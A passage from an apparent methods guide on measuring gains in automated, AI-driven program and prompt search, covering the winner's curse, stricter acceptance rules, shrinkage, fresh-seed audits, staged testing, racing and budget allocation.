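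With 16 questions, the measured gains from later changes were too high by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the model predicted. A likely reason is that the questions stay the same, so the current version keeps its lucky score and a challenger has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in". It can block real improvements, but it also blocks many harmful changes.

This may explain why drawing new questions every round did not help. Hu and Tang tried it in one setting, TREC with 64 questions, and ran three searches each way. The searches accepted 33 changes with new questions each round, 13 of them harmful, and 16 changes with fixed questions, 4 of them harmful. The final true gain was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with fixed ones. Three searches are too few to show that new questions do harm in general. But if most proposals are bad, each new draw gives them another chance to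 score well by luck.

The problem also affects current tools. GEPA, which evolves instructions for language models, picks its final version by the score on a validation set. Hu and Tang started it from an already strong program. With 16 validation questions, it showed gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, when the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1. With 256, it showed 3.0 and 3.7, and the true gains were 0.8 and 1.9. (GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets, so this doesn't cast doubt on their published gains.)

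The small validation set did not detectably harm GEPA's search, perhaps because it left enough computing time to try about ten times as many programs. Its scores were good enough to guide the search but nearly useless as a measure of progress. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) criticises most automated research systems for using one score for both purposes. It recommends separating the two, as in fuzz testing, where a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. A signal that takes little compute guides that search, and a separate, protected check determines what counts as a bug.

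### Stricter rules for accepting a change

One possible remedy is to require more than a higher score. Hu and Tang tested three such rules:

- **A significance test.** Like REUSE, this looks only at the questions where one version succeeds and the other fails, but it always applies the ordinary 5% level.
- **Select, then confirm.** This picks the best version on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also beats the current one on the other half.
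- **A calibrated threshold.** This uses an earlier pilot to estimate how good proposed changes usually are. It accepts a change only if the best estimate of its true effect is positive.

None of them beat greedy acceptance over whole searches. With 16 questions, the calibrated threshold averaged 2.1 points lower and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, though both differences could be due to chance. The test of the calibrated threshold could reliably detect only an advantage of about 3.2 points or more, so a smaller benefit is possible.

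The significance test did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. With 16 questions, a new version needs at least five wins and no losses to pass, which even good changes rarely achieve. Across 16 searches, the test accepted 3 changes, none of them harmful, while greedy acceptance allowed 41, of which 7 were harmful. As with REUSE, the stricter rule let through fewer harmful changes but did not produce a better final result.

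The calibrated threshold helped when Hu and Tang judged single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, it gained 0.77 points per decision over greedy acceptance, mainly by accepting far fewer changes. On a reused set, the current version's lucky score may already make acceptance strict enough. A threshold therefore seems more useful if the evaluator redraws the panel each round.

*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents that shares a current best program, the champion. If a new program's gain is within the measured range of noise, an agent reruns the program on a second seed before making it the champion.

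Retesting a winning change takes little compute, but it is a weak check if the change only has to beat the champion's score again. Suppose a change has no effect and the champion's recorded score is accurate. The change will beat that score half the time in each test, so a quarter of useless changes will pass both. If the champion's score is one standard deviation too high, only about 2.5% will pass, but many good changes will fail too.

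This system promotes a change without a second run if its gain is larger than the noise range. If that range is two standard deviations, about one useless change in 44 will exceed it by luck, so an agent that tries 100 useless changes should expect about two false promotions. Jain and Linares reduce this risk by applying their threshold to the average of new runs, which the search could not have picked for being lucky.

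### Correcting the winner's score

Shrinkage corrects a winner's score without any new runs. It multiplies the winner's lead over the average candidate by the genuine share, s²/(s² + e²). In the earlier example, it would reduce a lead of 8.8 points to 3.2. The evaluator can estimate e from repeated runs, and s² by subtracting e² from the variance of the candidates' scores.

Hu and Tang compared shrinkage with a small audit, which scores only the starting instruction and a late version on questions that the search never used. The table covers 151 searches with 16 questions each. The average true gain across these searches was 6.2 points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and scatter.

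| Way of estimating the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the search | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 new questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 new questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 new questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage was nearly right on average, but in individual greedy settings its average error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. It relies on the differences between candidates, so it can't detect luck they all share. That is a serious weakness on a reused panel, where each new version may inherit the previous one's luck.

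The 64-question audit was much more accurate and took only a tenth as many evaluations as the search. But its typical error of 5.7 points was still almost as large as the average true gain. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

An evaluator can audit several finalists by re-scoring them on fresh seeds. When Metoyer did this, the scores of all three of his CMA-ES finalists fell. Each new score is unbiased on its own, but the highest is likely to be inflated by luck. With five equally good finalists and a standard error of 2 points, the best new score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Picking the winner by these scores makes the fresh seeds a selection set, so the winner needs one more run on a final set to get a fair score.

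| Remedy | What it provides | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of two standard deviations | About a 2% chance of accepting one useless candidate, if the noise estimate is right | Testing many candidates: with 16, the chance that at least one passes is 31% |
| Second seed | Fewer false gains, but no fixed error rate | Trying more seeds until one confirms the gain |
| 5% significance test | At most a 5% chance of accepting one useless candidate | Choosing the best of several candidates first, or reusing the panel |
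| Shrinkage | A score that is right on average, if the errors are independent and the spreads are known | Luck that the candidates share |
| Fresh seeds | An unbiased score for each finalist | Reporting the highest of the new scores, or revising a candidate and using the same seeds again |

### Checking someone else's claimed gain

The following test works even if nobody knows how many candidates the agent tried.

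1. *Freeze the candidate.* Save its code, settings and any trained weights, and allow no more changes. If the claim is about a training method, plan to retrain with new seeds instead of testing the one saved model.

2. *Run the baseline again.* Its old score may have been unlucky, which would make any successor look better. In Hu and Tang's tests of another tool, MIPROv2, the starting program's score on sets of 16 TREC questions ranged from 30 points below its true accuracy to 7 above. Give the baseline the same hardware and time limit as the candidate.

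3. *Fix the analysis.* Decide which score to use, how many pairs to run and how to treat failures. Count a crash as a failure by the candidate. If the machine was at fault, repeat both runs in the pair.

4. *Draw new seeds.* Use the distribution that the claim is about, and draw the seeds only after freezing the candidate. The person who made the claim should not choose them.

5. *Run the candidate and the baseline in pairs.* Check that they really do face the same random events. In a case from *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), an agent switched to a version of its code that ran jobs one at a time. The seed was the same, but each problem now received different random numbers. After a review found the mistake, the agent restored a separate seed for each problem and ran the candidate again.

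6. *Report the average difference with an interval.* For a large number of independent pairs, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

7. *Publish the result whatever it is.* Anyone who tests 20 useless changes in this way should expect about one interval to exclude zero by luck, so publish the failed tests too.

Suppose an agent claims a gain of 7 points, and 100 new pairs give an average difference of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 1, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 3.5. This interval rules out a gain of 7 but not a small improvement. If the true gain is 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 350 pairs.

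## Keeping the cost down

Confirming one claimed gain can take hundreds of runs, and a search has to score many candidates before there is a gain to confirm. The bill for testing is

cost = candidates × scenarios × seeds × price of one run

Suppose a run costs 5 cents. Testing 200 candidates on 100 scenarios with one seed per scenario takes 20,000 runs and costs $1,000. With five seeds per scenario, it costs $5,000. Writing the candidates also costs money, but often much less. Peng and colleagues spent at most about 5 cents per candidate on language models, the price of one run in this example.

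### Panel size against number of candidates

With a fixed budget, testing each candidate on a larger panel of seeds and scenarios means testing fewer candidates. Longer runs also use up the budget, so *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2009) treats this as a three-way trade-off between the number of candidates, the size of the panel and the length of each run.

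The formulas for the winner's curse show why both extremes do badly. Suppose the budget is 1,000 runs, the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 3, and single runs have a variance of 500, as in the earlier examples. The evaluator picks the candidate with the highest average score. Leads are measured in points above the average candidate.

| Runs per candidate | Candidates | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
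|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 73 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 20 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 250 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.8 |

If each candidate gets only one run, the winner is nearly a random pick. An evaluator that gives four candidates 250 runs each ranks them accurately, but none of them is likely to be very good. The best number of runs per candidate depends on how much the candidates differ. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 10, about ten runs each would be best.

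Researchers who tune algorithms automatically faced this problem long before AI agents did. *ParamILS*, first published in 2009, compared searches that ran each setting 1, 10 or 100 times. With one run, the search was fast but its choices did badly on new problems, as in the later test of SMAC. For one solver, it picked a setting worse than the solver's default, an effect known as over-tuning. Ten runs were a good compromise, and 100 were slow but gave better results than ten if the search had enough time.

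A small panel is worth using only if the evaluations it saves go towards testing more candidates, as seems to have happened with GEPA. Hu and Tang also tested MIPROv2, which chooses from a largely fixed pool of instructions, so a smaller panel doesn't give it more candidates. On the question-sorting task, its true gain was 5.8 points with a panel of 16 questions and 11.4 with 256.

### Testing in stages

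An evaluator doesn't have to use the same panel for every candidate. It can give all of them a small test and save the large one for those that do well. For 200 candidates:

1. Run all 200 on five scenarios, which takes 1,000 runs.
2. Run the best 40 on 25 new scenarios, which takes another 1,000.
3. Run the best eight on 100 new scenarios, which takes 800.

This takes 2,800 runs instead of 20,000, or $140 instead of $1,000. Keeping the earlier results and adding only 20 and then 75 scenarios would cut it to 2,400 runs. But the 40 survivors got through partly by luck on the first five scenarios, so reusing those scores would inflate their later averages.

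AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models, has an optional version of this called an evaluation cascade. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe test sets of increasing difficulty, where a program moves on only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. A small-scale run comes first, to catch programs that don't work. They consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours on each candidate, so a thousand candidates could take 100,000 hours without a cascade. They also spread each evaluation over many machines, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute.

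The main risk is that the first stage drops the best candidate. With the spreads used above, the best of 200 is truly about 8 points better than average, but an average of five runs has a standard error of 10, so the best candidate would make the top 40 only about half the time. Letting 80 through would raise that to about 70%, but would take 1,000 more runs. Pairing helps more. If shared scenarios and seeds give the scores a correlation of 0.8, the best candidate makes the top 40 about 80% of the time. Losing it is also not a serious problem, since the second best is typically only about a point behind.

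A biased first stage does more damage than a noisy one. If the first five scenarios contain no surge in demand, the scheduler that copes best with surges may be dropped before it reaches a scenario that has one. Ordering tests by difficulty has a similar problem, because a routing program with a long set-up phase may look slow on small maps even if it is the fastest on large ones.

Quick tests can also mislead. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026), a machine learning paper, used one pass through the training data as a stand-in for twenty. It argues that taking the very top of thousands of such scores tends to select candidates the quick test overrates, and that drawing far fewer candidates avoids this. The study didn't include the control that would separate the two effects, which was to pick a small random subset and train it fully, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.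 The practical answer is to send a group of candidates to the next stage, never just the top one. Sending a few random rejects through the full panel is also worthwhile. If they often beat the survivors, the first stage needs more scenarios or different ones.

If the first stage always uses the same five scenarios, an agent can tune its programs to them. It gets nothing from the later stages until it passes those five, so they become the benchmark for most of the search. The tuned programs will fill the 40 places and push out better general programs, even if every tuned program then fails. To prevent this, the evaluator should draw the first-stage scenarios from a large pool, include every family, and change the draw between rounds. All the candidates in a round should still face the same draw. A candidate shouldn't be able to tell which stage it is in, from the time limit or anything else.

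### Racing

Fixed stages drop a fixed number of candidates, however close the scores are. Racing drops a candidate only when the evidence against it is strong enough. The best-known tool for this is irace, a free package for tuning algorithms. According to López-Ibáñez, Pérez Cáceres and colleagues (2020), in *The irace Package*, the user supplies the parameters to tune, a set of training problems, a script that runs one setting on one problem, and a cap on total runs or time. With the recommended settings, a race goes roughly like this:

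1. Run every candidate on the same five scenarios.
2. Rank the candidates on each scenario, and test whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
3. If they do, drop the candidates that are significantly worse at the 5% level.
4. Add one scenario and test again, until few enough candidates remain or the budget for the race runs out.

The tool then creates new candidates similar to the survivors and starts another race.

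Suppose four schedulers are equally good. The chance that a particular one comes last on all five scenarios is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so dropping a scheduler with that record is fairly safe. If two schedulers keep swapping places, both stay in and get more runs.

The 5% level applies to a single test, but a race tests after every new scenario, so the chance of wrongly dropping a good candidate at some point is higher than 5%. Ranks also ignore the size of a win, so a race can drop a candidate that usually loses narrowly and occasionally wins by a lot, even if that candidate has the best mean.

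### More runs for the current best

When candidates arrive one at a time, as they do from most agents, there may be no group of candidates to race. ParamILS and SMAC instead compare each new candidate with the current best. In FocusedILS, a version of ParamILS, a new setting gets one run at a time, on the same problems and seeds already used for the current best. It loses as soon as it falls behind over the same runs. To win, it has to match the current best over at least as many runs. The winner then gets bonus runs, with more given the longer the search has gone without an improvement.

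A bad setting may therefore get only one or two runs, while the current best gets many. After five hours of tuning on each of five test problems, the settings in first place had averaged between about 500 and 1,600 runs. By then, any early luck has mostly averaged out. SMAC similarly gives the current best extra runs during the search. According to *On the Configuration of More and Less Expressive Logic Programs* (2022), a new setting replaces the current best only if it is still ahead after the same number of runs.

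FocusedILS did significantly better on new problems than a fixed 100 runs per setting in three of the five cases. For a solver working on graph colouring, the average time was 20.4 seconds with the default settings (counting each timeout as 50 seconds), 0.59 with settings chosen using the fixed 100 runs, and 0.32 with those chosen by FocusedILS. FocusedILS did slightly, but not significantly, worse in the other two cases, which had the most varied problems, where a few runs are a poor guide to the rest. The bonus runs also have to come from new scenarios, because more runs on a small fixed set only measure more precisely how well a candidate fits that set.

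*ParamILS* also saves time by stopping some runs early, in a way that never changes the outcome of a comparison. If the current best solved 100 problems in 10 seconds altogether, the evaluator can stop a challenger that has already used more than 10 seconds, even if it is still on the first problem. In one case this allowed four times as many rounds of search in the same five hours, and the search reached equally good settings up to about ten times faster.

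The same method works for any score with an upper limit. Suppose the current best averages 80 out of 100 on 100 scenarios, for a total of 8,000, and a challenger has averaged 45 on the first 40 scenarios. Even perfect scores on the other 60 would bring its total to only 7,800, so the evaluator can skip them.

Stopping runs more aggressively is riskier. On a set of knapsack problems, nine of ten tuning runs found settings that averaged under two seconds. In the tenth, the limits were so tight that every run failed, and the tuner chose a setting that couldn't solve any of the test problems. Short time limits can also cause over-tuning that new scenarios don't reveal. In another case, settings tuned with a limit of 300 seconds did well on new problems under the same limit, but the advantage didn't carry over to a limit of an hour.

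### Close and noisy contenders

A method from simulation research, *optimal computing budget allocation*, calculates how to divide runs among a fixed group of candidates so as to have the best chance of picking the right one. For each candidate other than the leader, the number of runs should be proportional to

(standard deviation of its runs / its gap to the leader)²

Suppose B is 2 points behind the leader A, C is 4 behind and D is 10 behind, and the runs of all four have a standard deviation of 10. The formula gives B, C and D weights of 25, 6.25 and 1. When all the candidates are equally noisy, A's weight is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other weights, or about 25.8. A budget of 580 runs then gives A 258, B 250, C 62 and D 10. An equal split would give each candidate 145 runs and waste most of D's share. If the standard deviation of D's runs were three times as large,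 D's weight would be nine times as large.

The evaluator doesn't know the gaps or the noise in advance, so they start with perhaps ten runs each, calculate the shares, use part of the budget and recalculate. The formula assumes independent runs. If the runs are paired, the relevant noise is the noise in the differences. If B were only 0.1 points behind, the formula would also use almost the whole budget to measure a difference too small to matter. It is better to set the smallest improvement worth detecting beforehand and treat any smaller difference as a tie.

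### Measured effects on held-out problems

The clearest test of these methods with AI-written programs is in *AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It took three systems in which a language model evolves algorithms and changed only how the evaluator tested the candidates. Four of the methods used a fixed number of scenarios per candidate, which was one, a quarter of the panel, half of it or all of it. The other two were adaptive. One was successive halving, a form of staged testing, set to drop about a fifth of the candidates at each stage, and the other was racing with irace's recommended settings. Every method got the same number of runs and five searches per setting. *AdaEva* then ranked the resulting programs on held-out problems that differed from the search panel in size or source.

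The table averages those ranks over search systems and two language models. A rank of 1 is best and 6 is worst.

| Task (full panel) | One scenario | Quarter | Half | Full panel | Staged | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing (25) | **2.9** | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Route planning (64) | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 | **2.1** |
| Factory scheduling (64) | 4.9 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.8 | **2.4** |
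| Numerical search (72) | 5.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | **1.8** |

The full panel, which these systems use by default, was a poor choice on three of the four tasks. One route-planning search was limited to 6,400 runs, enough to test only 100 programs on all 64 scenarios. It used nearly all of those runs to get as far as the other methods got in the first third. On the fourth task, numerical search, the full panel beat every smaller fixed panel, because the functions differ so much that a small sample often ranks programs wrongly.

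In bin packing, all 25 scenarios ranked a test group of programs in exactly the same order, so one scenario was enough and most of the racing method's minimum of five were unnecessary. Racing still dropped 93% of the candidates there at its first test. It used more scenarios where the rankings differed more, averaging 19 per candidate in factory scheduling and 23 in numerical search. By adjusting the number of scenarios like this, a designer can avoid the worst choices without knowing beforehand how similar the rankings will be. At least one of the two adaptive methods finished in the top two in 13 of the 14 combinations of system, task and language model.

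The comparison somewhat favours the adaptive methods, because they tested 2.5 to 10.1 times as many candidates as the full panel did and Nguyen and colleagues didn't count the resources used to write them. This hardly matters when a run takes far more resources than writing a candidate, but it could cancel the advantage when runs take almost none. Ranks also don't show how much better the winning programs were.

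### Three budgets

When runs take milliseconds, staging isn't worth the trouble, apart from a quick check for programs that crash. At 10 milliseconds per run, testing 200 candidates on 1,000 scenarios takes 33 minutes on one processor, and a final set of 10,000 runs takes under two minutes. The danger is that the agent can make a huge number of submissions, so limits on feedback and frequent new seeds matter more than saving runs.

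**When runs take minutes**, staging saves the most. At two minutes per run, the full test of 200 candidates takes 667 machine-hours. The three-stage version takes 93, which is less than two hours on 50 machines. Racing is a better choice if the pilot shows that the ranking of candidates varies a lot between scenarios. With either method, it is worth stopping hopeless candidates early.

**Runs that take hours.** Suppose the budget covers 300 three-hour runs. One reasonable split is to run 40 candidates on three scenarios each, the best ten on six more and the best three on another 20, which uses 240 runs. The other 60 are enough to run the winner and the baseline in 30 pairs. If the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points, 30 pairs can reliably detect only gains of about 5 points or more, so the benchmark's designers shouldn't claim that it can reliably detect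 smaller ones.

With runs this expensive, letting the agent experiment before it submits can also save money. Peng and colleagues found that agents that could write and run their own experiments matched a rival system's final result within 20 official evaluations in five of six cases, while the rival used 180. The experiments made the language-model bill several times larger, though it stayed under $5 per search. The count of official evaluations excludes these experiments, so the approach saves money only if the agent has a cheap simulator to run them on.

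### What to protect when money is short

The final set is the most important one to protect. With a poor search set, the search may miss a better program, but an accurate final score still shows how good the chosen one is. Without a final set, the winner's only score is the one used to select it. In the three-stage example, if the eight finalists were equally good, the best of their 100-run averages would be about 3 points too high. Running the winner and the baseline on 100 fresh pairs takes 200 runs, which adds $10 to the $140 cost.

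The first thing to cut is repeated seeds on the same scenario, since they add the least information about average performance. The next is the number of candidates or the size of the middle stage, whichever the pilot suggests matters less. It is better to thin out the scenarios within a family before dropping a whole family, because a missing family biases every score and extra runs won't reveal the bias.

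A small final set still gives a fair estimate, but with a wide interval. If even that is too expensive, researchers should publish the winner's score as a search score, along with the number of candidates it beat and the number of runs the score is based on.
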